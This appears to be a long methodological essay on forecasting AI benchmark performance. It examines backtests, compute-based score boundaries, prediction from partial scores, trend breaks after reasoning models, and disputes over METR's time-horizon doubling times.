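The backtest covered six leaderboard benchmarks but none of the three agent benchmarks. The leaderboard benchmarks mostly require a single answer, while an agent has to plan, use tools and recover from its own mistakes. The backtest shows that a sigmoid function of Elo predicts leaderboard scores fairly well. The forecasts depend on whether it also predicts the success of agents, which the backtest did not test.

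Some independent evidence supports this link. Ruan and colleagues predicted results on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from simpler tests. They fitted a sigmoid to all but the best-performing 10% of models and accurately predicted the scores of the held-out models, even though these scored more than 10 points higher than any model in the training set. This suggests that agent tasks and ordinary benchmarks depend on much the same abilities.

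The evidence is thin, though. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The models were split by strength rather than date, so the test doesn't show how well the relationship holds over time. Ruan and colleagues also used three principal components instead of one, and their fitted formula weighted HumanEval, a programming test, heavily. None of the six leaderboard benchmarks tests programming, so the backtest includes nothing like SWE-bench Verified.

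Elicitation is another source of error that the backtest leaves out. The leaderboard ran every model the same way, so its scores didn't depend on how hard anyone tried to get the best out of a model. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts for low and high elicitation are 33 points apart, about three and a half times the backtest's RMSE for date to Elo. According to the paper, little effort went into eliciting its agents' abilities, and many improvements are probably possible. Publishing both forecasts was sensible, but readers still have to guess which level of effort will apply in January 2026.

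### More than a year ahead

Most of the backtest's forecasts extended only a few weeks ahead, while the published ones extended more than a year. How much extra error to expect over the longer period depends on whether the trend stays the same.

Suppose it does, and the line is fitted to nine frontier records spread evenly over 18 months, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. (Nine is the number of records on MMLU-Pro among all 38 models.) The line's forecast then has a typical error of 1.21σ six weeks after the last record and 1.78σ sixteen months after it. If the 9.5-point RMSE of date to Elo came entirely from the line and grew in the same proportion, it would become about 14 points. A forecast of 66% with a typical error of 14 points is still useful to someone deciding how soon to prepare for capable cyber agents.

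If the pace changes just after the last record, however, the extra error grows in proportion to the time elapsed. After sixteen months it is about eleven times as large as after six weeks. A change that makes a forecast for the following year badly wrong would therefore barely affect the errors measured in a backtest with short blocks.

OpenAI's first reasoning models brought such a change in September 2024, just as the backtest's data end. The open models in the test blocks came out before that approach spread, so all three splits train and test on the same kind of model. The backtest therefore doesn't measure how accurate date to Elo is when developers find a new way to improve models. The forecasts had the same weakness. Apollo Research acknowledges that nearly all the models behind them improved mainly through larger and better initial training. The only exception was an agent based on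 OpenAI's o1, which supplied one of the high-elicitation results.

The paper said that this plausibly made even the high-elicitation forecasts too conservative, and some of its authors believed that it did. That judgement came from knowledge of reasoning models rather than from the backtest, which gave no way to estimate the size of the correction. The paper also warned that frontier models are few almost by definition, and that the small sample should imply large uncertainty. Predicting Elo separately helps with this, because the line from date to Elo can use models that nobody has tested on the agent benchmark, but it doesn't increase the number of frontier models.

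A further test block of reasoning models would have been the natural next check, but Hugging Face's leaderboard didn't last long enough to provide a good one. In March 2025, three weeks after the forecasts appeared, burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement on the company's site. Anyone who wants to extend the backtest now has to run the six benchmarks on newer models themselves or start again with a different set of scores.

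## Tests on later releases when something is already known about the new model

A conditional forecast uses some fact about the new model, such as its training compute or its scores on a few other benchmarks. An unconditional forecast uses only what people knew at the forecast origin. In the 2025 backtest, training compute, Elo and PC-1 were conditional predictors whenever the tester supplied their true values.

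Conditional forecasts can help a laboratory estimate what score a model will reach with a chosen training budget. They can also help a tester who has run five benchmarks on a new model estimate its scores on the others and decide which are worth paying for. But a method that does both well may still be no help in predicting how capable the best model will be on a given future date.

The difference can be written as an equation. Let *y* be the new model's score and *x* the fact about it. If both are uncertain at the forecast origin, then

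$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[y\mid x]\big)$$

A conditional backtest measures the first term on the right, the error that remains once *x* is known. The tester supplies the true value of *x*, which removes the second term, the error from not knowing *x*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curve predicts scores from compute with an RMSE of 3 points in a backtest that uses each model's actual compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. A forecaster looking a year ahead might know the next leading model's compute only to within a factor of 2.5, which is a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log₁₀ scale. That uncertainty adds an error of 6 points, so the total error is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7 points, compared with 3 in the backtest.

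The gap is usually wider when the known fact is a set of scores. Five scores from next year's best model would largely show how capable it is, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

### Knowing the training compute

Zhang and colleagues studied the same Hugging Face leaderboard and the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues, but with thousands of open models instead of 38. They asked what score a model can reach for a given amount of pre-training compute, the compute that goes into the base model before anyone fine-tunes it. For each benchmark they fitted a boundary that 98% of models should not exceed:

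$$q(z)=y_0+L\,\sigma(a+\beta z)$$

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, *y*₀ is the floor of the curve, *y*₀ + *L* is its ceiling, and β can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute rises.

They avoided fitting the maximum score because a single odd model can set it. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

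The models fall into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next, which gives three tests. This is a rolling scheme, because each fit uses only the models from its own period. With so many models, discarding the older ones reduces precision only slightly, and comparing neighbouring periods shows directly whether the boundary has moved.

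They compared the sigmoid with three alternatives. The table gives averages, in percentage points, over the three tests and six benchmarks. Calibration error is the absolute difference between 98% and the share of models at or below the boundary, measured within bands of compute.

| Boundary | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
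| One constant for all models | 4.12 | 3.60 | 0.62 |
| A separate constant for each band of compute | 1.66 | 2.81 | 0.50 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.83 | 2.41 | 0.49 |
| Sigmoid | 1.84 | 2.21 | 0.49 |

The constant uses no information about the new model, so it serves as the unconditional baseline. Knowing the model's compute cuts the calibration error from 3.60 to 2.21 points and the pinball loss by about a fifth. The separate constants have the lowest calibration error in the period they were fitted on, but their error also rises the most in the next period, from 1.66 to 2.81 points, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

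A calibration error of 2.21 points is weak evidence for the sigmoid on its own, because an uninformative boundary of 100% for every model would score better. No model could exceed that boundary, so its error would be exactly 2 points in every band. It would do badly on pinball loss, however, with about 1.2 points if models averaged 40% on a benchmark, so the evidence for the sigmoid comes from the two measures together.

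On four of the benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), at least 96% of the later models scored under the boundary in every test, when 98% should have.

The boundary for mathematics kept rising. The largest miss came in the first test, where too many models from the summer of 2024 beat the boundary fitted to earlier ones. The same problem was milder on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Changes in grading may explain some of the rise in mathematics. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) excludes the mathematics scores from its main date-based tests on this leaderboard because they came from three versions of the grading program, and the version used depended on when a model was submitted.

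### What the compute test leaves out

Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only on models whose compute fell within the range covered by both periods. This is a fair test of whether the relationship between compute and scores has changed, because it excludes errors from extending a curve beyond its data. But the next leading model often uses more compute than any model before it, and the test leaves out such models.

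Two curves can agree closely within the range of the data but diverge outside it. For example, two sigmoids can both pass through 20% at 10²³ FLOP and 40% at 10²⁴, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 70%. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP they are never much more than 1 point apart, so they would be hard to distinguish using noisy scores. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the first gives 83% and the second 66%.

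The later models are also only partly new, because most leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models. A fine-tuned version keeps the compute figure of its base. The paper's list of the most common base models in each period covers 1,115 entries for January to March 2025. Of these, 990 used a base model that at least ten entries in the previous period had also used. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 197. The test therefore mostly shows whether people got better at fine-tuning existing models over three months, and is much weaker evidence of how a new generation of base models will do.

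Zhang and colleagues also ran the same six benchmarks on about 2,400 open models that had never been on the leaderboard, which closed in March 2025. These models were dated from April 2024 to March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the boundary had risen for models with a lot of compute but hardly at all for small ones.

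This is encouraging, since some of the models came out a year after the last data in the fit. But a boundary that is too high passes such a check easily. About 20 of every 1,000 new models should score above a correct 98% boundary, so finding almost none above it would also count against the boundary. Old base models again account for most of the added models, at least 78% of the 1,346 that the paper breaks down by base.

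The stability also depends on what the forecaster knows about the new model. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the boundary from a model's size and release date instead of its compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers have been training small models on more and more data, so a model of a given size now gets far more training compute than before.

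How much a forecaster gains from knowing a new model's compute also depends on the benchmark, and the gain would be very small where more compute brings little or no improvement. On the first version of the leaderboard, which used other tests, several boundaries rose sharply between the first two periods and then stopped rising. By the third period, more compute brought little or no improvement on any of the tests except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Among leading models in Epoch AI's data, many of them closed, scores on a hard subset of GPQA rose with compute, but scores on two mathematics benchmarks did not.

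Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method or architecture could raise the whole boundary. Too many models would then exceed it in the next period, which would be the signal to refit. The procedure is therefore a good way to notice a change, but only after the new models have been released.

### Knowing a few of the model's own scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave their method more to work with. Their table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled from public sources, and the method fills in the rest. On a standardized log-odds scale, the prediction for model *m* on benchmark *b* is

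$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+u_m\cdot v_b$$

The first three terms are the overall average, how far the model's known scores lie above or below it, and how easy the benchmark is. The last term is a correction built from two numbers per model and two per benchmark, which can account for, for example, a model being better at coding than at mathematics.

The formula doesn't use the release date. If none of the new model's scores are known, there is no basis for placing it above or below average, so the natural prediction for each benchmark is the older models' average score. This prediction is bound to be too low for a new leading model.

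Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. They chose this release period before looking at the errors. For each model, they fitted the method only to earlier releases, gave it 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest. This is in effect an expanding window with a separate origin for each model.

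| Scores revealed | Reported median error, in points | Estimated median error on hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.0 |

The last column is a rough estimate of what the median error would be if revealed scores were left out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, which lowers the median as more scores are revealed. A typical model in their table has 31 scores. When 10 are revealed, the 10 smallest errors are all zeros, so the median is only the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors. The estimate assumes a model with 31 scores and normally distributed errors.

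By that estimate, ten scores reduce the typical error to about half of what it is with one score, rather than to less than a third. Most of the reduction comes from the first five scores. An error of 5 or 6 points is small enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but too large to distinguish two leading models that are 2 points apart.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that a few scores from the new model help more than additional older models. This is plausible, since one score already shows roughly how strong the new model is, and no amount of data on older models can do that. But their test varied the number of revealed scores while always using whatever history existed when the model came out, so it doesn't compare the two directly.

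In another experiment, they found that the age of the models used to fit the method also affects its accuracy, even when some of the newest models' scores are known. They sorted the 84 models by date into thirds, revealed three scores for each model in the newest third, and predicted their other scores. The errors were smaller when they fitted the method to the middle third than when they fitted it to the oldest third (p = 0.002).

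The test also differs from practice because the revealed scores are chosen at random. A developer announcing a model chooses which results to publish and has an obvious reason to favor good ones. Predictions from those scores could be too high in a way that this test would not detect.

The method also needs comparable models in the table. Forecasting the frontier means predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider that problem outside the scope of their method and think the scaling approach of Ruan and colleagues is better suited to it.

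### When the result depends on the cutoff date

Smola also predicts a new model's scores from a few known ones, but chooses which benchmarks to run. The correlations between benchmarks come from the older models' scores. A selection rule picks, say, five benchmarks to run on the new model, and a linear regression based on those correlations predicts its scores on the others.

Two of the rules did best in ordinary cross-validation. "Facility location" is designed to give each benchmark at least one close match among those selected. "Explained variance" picks benchmarks that together account for as much of the variation in all the scores as possible.

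Smola split several datasets by date, including the benchmark data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was split at four cutoffs. The test at each cutoff excluded benchmarks released on or after that date, because no forecaster could have used them then. The table shows R², where 1 means perfect predictions, for five selected benchmarks. The last column is a control in which facility location predicts a random sample of models instead of the later ones.

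| Cutoff | Older models | Later models | Facility location | Explained variance | Random choice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 83 | 194 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| July 2025 | 164 | 113 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| January 2026 | 194 | 83 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Facility location did best by a wide margin in the July 2024 test, but explained variance did best in the January 2026 test. Missing data partly explains this difference. A later model counts towards a rule's result only if it has a score on at least one of the benchmarks the rule picked. In the July 2024 test, that left 65 models for facility location and 12 for explained variance, so the two results come from different sets of models.

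The control column is a reason to read these R² values with caution. In July 2024, facility location seems to have predicted later models' scores far better than it predicted those of a random sample of the same models. This is because R² here compares a method's squared errors with those of a forecast that repeats the older models' average, and the later models scored far above that average. A method that predicts the overall improvement can therefore get a high R² even if it can't tell one new model from another.

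The effect can be large. In an invented example, the older models average 50% on a benchmark, and four new ones score 78, 80, 82 and 84%. A forecast of 78% for all four has an R² of 0.99 measured against the old average, but −1.8 measured against the new models' own average of 81%. The negative value means that the forecast is less accurate than predicting 81% for every new model.

Smola made this adjustment, and for the January 2025 cutoff facility location went from 0.64 to −0.96. None of the rules stayed above zero. On HELM Lite, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, its R² went from 0.72 to 0.37. The predictions had captured that the new models were better overall, but much less about how they differed from one another. (The adjusted figure is a hard standard, since a real forecaster wouldn't know the new average either.)

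Results on the Hugging Face leaderboard were much steadier. At three cutoffs between October 2024 and March 2025, facility location had an R² of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.77, against about 0.70 for the controls. That fits what Zhang and colleagues found there, and the reason is probably the same. The leaderboard changes slowly because it is full of fine-tuned versions of the same base models, while Epoch AI's data follow the leading models.

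The tests at the four Epoch cutoffs are not independent, because the models released after January 2026 appear in all of them. Each cutoff is also a single split, and Smola's confidence intervals account for the choice of later models but not for how much the selected benchmarks would change if the older models were slightly different.

### Comparing what the forecaster knew

The errors from the three studies can't be ranked because one is a share of models, one is a median in points and one is an R². Comparing what each forecaster knew is more useful.

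| Study | Known about the new model | Fitted to | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-training compute | Models from the previous period | The score that 98% of such models stay at or below |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 1, 5 or 10 of its scores, chosen at random | All earlier models in the table | Its other scores |
| Smola | Its scores on up to five benchmarks, chosen in advance | All models before the cutoff | Its other scores |

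Compute is the only one of these facts that can be known long before release, and usually only the developer knows it. It also gives the weakest forecast, a limit for models of that kind rather than a score for a particular model. In the other two studies, someone must already have tested the model. The cutoff may be a year or more before the release, but the forecast is made after the release, so its real horizon is close to zero.

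The 2025 backtest by Pimpale and colleagues shows how much such facts can improve forecasts for a single set of models. When they predicted every model in their test blocks, forecasts based on PC-1 had less than half the RMSE of forecasts based on release date. However, they calculated PC-1 from the new model's other scores, which a forecaster at the origin would not have had.

To turn a conditional method into a real forecast, the tester must also predict the fact it takes as given. At each origin, the tester extends the trend in compute or general capability using only earlier data, then puts the predicted value into the formula in place of the true one. The two-step method that predicts Elo from date and then benchmark score from Elo works this way. Reporting the error with both the true and the predicted value, for the same models, shows how much of the error comes from each step. If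 most of it comes from the predicted value, a better curve from capability to benchmark scores won't help much, and the tester should work on improving the trend forecast.

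## Trend forecasts re-run from earlier dates

Forecasters who know only roughly when next year's models will appear, and nothing else about them, have to extend a trend. Ho and colleagues tested how accurate this would have been in September 2024. They fitted a straight line to the frontier scores on their capability scale, using only models released before that month, and extended it over the next year. The line was slightly too low. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

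They picked this origin because reasoning models were about to appear, and they call it in some sense the most pessimistic choice. It is reassuring that a straight line did so well even from that date. But this is a single forecast whose start date was chosen with hindsight, and the next change of pace could be larger.

### Where the line starts

The small error is surprising because the line fitted in June 2024 to five records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was much less accurate. It predicted 131.3 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The line's expanding window starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that the next 15 months look almost flat.

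Epoch AI's table begins 18 days earlier, with Meta's LLaMA-65B at 109.7. Counting that model as the first record raises the June 2024 slope from 2.3 to 9.3 points a year and the GPT-5 forecast to 140.3, which reduces the error from 18.7 points to 9.7. But LLaMA-65B was never the best model in the world, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was older and better. It sets a record only because the table omits models from before 2023, so the improvement in the forecast is accidental.

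Ho and colleagues' own scores also rise slowly after GPT-4, by 0.21 units from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 0.17 a year. Their line was probably steeper because it included weaker models from before GPT-4.

### The change of pace in 2024

A structural break is a lasting change in the trend a method was fitted to. To look for one, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with a single bend to all their data, which ran to late 2025, and estimated the bend's date along with the slopes. The estimated date was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and by 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast.

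Epoch AI has since made two similar estimates on the ECI. One uses data from December 2021 to December 2025 and also fits a line with one bend. The other, from September 2026, fits separate lines to the records set by reasoning and non-reasoning models.

| Estimate | Frontier models | Slower pace, per year | Faster pace, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one bend | not stated | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 |
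| Epoch AI, one bend | 17 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, two kinds of model | 10 and 13 | 6.4 points | 14.2 points | 2.2 |

The estimates agree well, but they rely on much the same benchmark results, so they are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The 90% interval for the ratio in Epoch AI's one-bend fit runs from 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the line with a bend scored better than the straight line in 90% of samples on AIC and in about 80% on the stricter BIC (the criterion called SIC earlier). These results make it fairly clear that progress sped up, but the size of the speedup remains unclear.

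The April 2024 date is puzzling because it is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date also ends too early, in August 2024. This may be because Epoch AI's one-bend fit forces the two segments to meet, so it can't include a jump. In the September 2026 analysis, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, so the new models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster pace. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A fit without a jump would tend to put the bend too early for the same reason.

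A jump of 4.7 points equals about four months of progress at the new pace, and a forecast that misses it stays 4.7 points too low. Missing the change in slope adds about 8 points to that error each year.

### Noticing a change as it happens

All these estimates use data from long after the break. To find out how soon a forecaster could detect one, Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data. In a typical set-up, 600 models appear over ten years, and their capability rises by a steady amount each year until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. Each model takes a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. The method estimates capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, fits a line with one bend to the frontier, and reports a speed-up if the later slope is large enough compared with the earlier one.

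When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference.

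Two to three months is quick, but the method also raised many false alarms. On synthetic data with no change of pace, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method always catches a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40% at the average false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method, together with other evidence, to flag possible speed-ups that deserve a closer look.

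The false alarms occur partly because the date of the bend is not fixed. A few lucky scores near the end of the series can look like a faster trend if the bend is placed just before them. Real data may produce more false alarms, because real surprises can last, whereas the simulated noise is independent from model to model. A lasting jump could easily be mistaken for a change of slope.

The paper counts an acceleration as detected when the ratio reaches 2, so the 2024 speed-up, at 1.95, falls just short. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

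Forecasters may be facing the same problem again. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch AI's trend line from September gives a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of the interval. The comparison is doubtful because Epoch AI changed the index's estimation method in the same month, and one such score would be weak evidence of a new break anyway.

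### Long windows and short ones

As in the eight-quarter example, an expanding window averages the old pace with the new one. If the trend bends without a jump and the observations are evenly spread, the fitted slope is approximately

$$b_{\text{old}}+(3g^2-2g^3)\,(b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}})$$

where *g* is the share of the window that lies after the bend. After five years at the old pace and one at the new, *g* is 1/6, and the fitted slope has moved only 7% of the way to the new pace. After three years at the new pace it has moved 32% of the way, and it takes five years to get halfway. More frequent releases give recent data more weight and shorten the delay.

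A shorter window drops old data sooner, but it also makes the estimated slope less precise. When releases are evenly spaced, halving the window halves both the number of points and the time they span, which nearly triples the standard error of the slope.

The ECI records show both effects. The table gives forecasts from right after the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-5, using the scores as Epoch AI calculated them in September 2026. Each forecast is for the record set closest to a year later, and the number in brackets is the fitted slope in points per year.

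| Origin | Record being forecast | Actual score | Line through all records | Line through the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | 130.9 (2.3) | 141.1 (11.5) |
| December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 145.0 (8.4) | 166.4 (24.2) |
| August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 158.5 (12.3) | 160.6 (12.8) |

The expanding-window forecast is too low every time, although its error shrinks from 16.6 points to 4.0 as the window includes more of the new trend. The short-window forecast is much more accurate in June 2024 because the window excludes GPT-4. Six months later it is 11.4 points too high, because the window then includes the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini and o1, and the forecast extrapolates that jump at 24 points a year.

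Overall, the short window of four records has an RMSE of 7.6 points, against 11.4 for the expanding window. Using five records raises the short window's RMSE to 11.2, which removes nearly all of its advantage, and forecasters in June 2024 had no good reason to prefer four records to five.

### METR's doubling time

METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so its trend is usually given as a doubling time. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows each year by a factor of

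$$2^{12/d}$$

METR's best-known figure is a doubling time of about 7 months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. Since a revision in January 2026, the figure most often quoted is 4.3 months, or 6.9 times a year. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them is not all due to the revision. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for three starting dates, using both the original and revised task sets.

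| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The first row gives 3.6 rather than 3.3 because METR rounds 196 days up to 7 months.) The revision left the trend since 2019 unchanged, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. For models since 2023, the revision shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131. Changing the starting date has a larger effect than the revision, since moving it from 2019 to 2024 on the revised tasks cuts the doubling time by more than half.

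A forecaster who used the longest window in 2025 would have predicted far too little growth. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper. Doubling every 7 months would have given 2.4-fold growth. Estimates of the speed-up vary. Kwa and colleagues had already raised the possibility that the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4 in 2024, which would be a speed-up of 1.75 times. Epoch AI estimates a speed-up of 1.4 times and dates it to October 2024.

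The measurements are too noisy for the next release to show which of the three trends in the table is most accurate. METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later, by which time the three trends would have reached 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours. The measured value was 12 hours, closest to the fastest trend. But in a note on its modelling choices, METR also reports a result of 7.2 hours without the publicly available tasks, closest to the slowest trend. A handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well account for most of the difference.

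The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times behind the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If an error multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, it shifts the whole trend without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

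### An expanding-window test of eight curves

In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI used an expanding-window test to compare eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. One curve was a straight line, one was a line with an optional bend, and one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, curved upwards.

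For METR's series, the first training set ended in January 2024, and the window then grew by one observation at a time. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose six months as the main horizon. It also checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve ranked first.

The pair of separate lines did best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. But several of the upward curves did nearly as well on each of these, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise rate of growth. A single straight line did best on WeirdML, but that index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect there.

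This is better evidence than any in-sample fit, but the winning curve was chosen with hindsight. Nobody forecasting from early 2024 would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, because none existed. Epoch AI could include the split because by 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had changed the trend. The forecast also depends on knowing which kind of model is coming next. The test supports using the reasoning line now that there are plenty of reasoning models to fit it to, but it doesn't show that the method would have predicted the break.

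### Four curves that agree about the past

A 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. It fits METR's results with a Bayesian model borrowed from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty that depends partly on how long it takes people. It models ability over time with one of four curves: a straight line (ordinary exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve that levels off.

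The reanalysis compares the curves by leave-one-out cross-validation, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that each fitted model gives to results left out of the fit. The four totals differ by at most about 6 points, so the curves fit almost equally well. Their forecasts are far apart:

| Curve | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, 95% interval |
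|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The S-curve almost never reaches either level. Some forecasters use a time horizon of 125 years as a rough threshold for AI that can take over the work of programmers. Each interval is conditional on its curve being correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

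Leave-one-out can't settle the question because it hardly tests the curve over time. It normally leaves out one AI model's result on one task. The same model's results on all the other tasks stay in the fit, so its ability can be estimated from them, whatever the curve predicts for its release date. Leaving out whole AI models would be a harder test, but the data would still include models released shortly before and after most of them.

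Holding out the results of later models would be the right test, because each curve would be scored on how much probability it gave to those results. A curve that bends upwards too sharply would score lower for overconfident forecasts, and a straight line would score lower if growth sped up.

It might still take years to tell which forecast is better. Suppose the straight line and the quadratic agree on the time horizon in December 2025 and then follow their mean dates in the table. Their forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.3 after six months, 1.9 after a year, and 5.4 after two years. According to METR, the confidence interval for a single model often extends by a factor of 2 in both directions. A year of new models would therefore favor one forecast only weakly, particularly since models also scatter around any trend.

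Using an earlier origin doesn't solve this. For a two-year horizon with data ending in December 2025, the origin has to be December 2023, and METR's revised data include little from before then except two versions of GPT-4. A quadratic has three coefficients, so it can't be fitted. Epoch AI's expanding-window test, which did hold out later data, ended with several curves close together for much the same reason.

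### What METR's researchers replied

On its page of time-horizon estimates, METR supports an exponential trend by citing its original paper, where an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are reasonable grounds, but the comparison measures fit to past data and leaves out most of the recent models.

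In reply to the reanalysis, a METR researcher guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit well over the full range of METR's data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. The reanalysis was then extended to all the data, and the four totals came out even closer together, within about 3 points, so the older data didn't help separate the curves. The longer series has a kink around the middle of 2024, which none of the four smooth curves fits well. Adding old data also brought back the choice between long and short windows, since the early models may be a poor guide to the current pace.

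The other dispute was over the time horizon at 80% success. In the reanalysis, the author argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hardest ones lower the success rate. METR's researchers agreed that this variation should count, but said their method already captures most of it, since each curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks of every length. The author accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong.

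Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% time horizons about twice METR's, not ten times lower. He suspected that the reanalysis had overestimated the variation in difficulty by mixing tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length someone had only estimated. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human completion times.

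This large disagreement about current abilities changes the forecast dates less than the choice of curve does. In the reanalysis, switching between the two definitions of 80% success moves the mean date for the 125-year horizon by 10 months for the quadratic and 20 months for the straight line. Switching from the quadratic to the straight line moves it by about three years or more under either definition.

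## Information the forecaster would not have had

Sorting models by release date doesn't guarantee that a backtest uses only what a forecaster could have known, because someone may test a model, publish its score, or correct that score after the model's release. A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later corrections and additions.

Financial backtests can also use information that wasn't available at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a trading rule backtested from 2000 can use earnings figures that no investor had seen then.

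### Ratings that move when new models arrive

Chatbot Arena at first updated its Elo ratings vote by vote, as chess federations do game by game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why the organisers switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for the chance that people prefer model A to model B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

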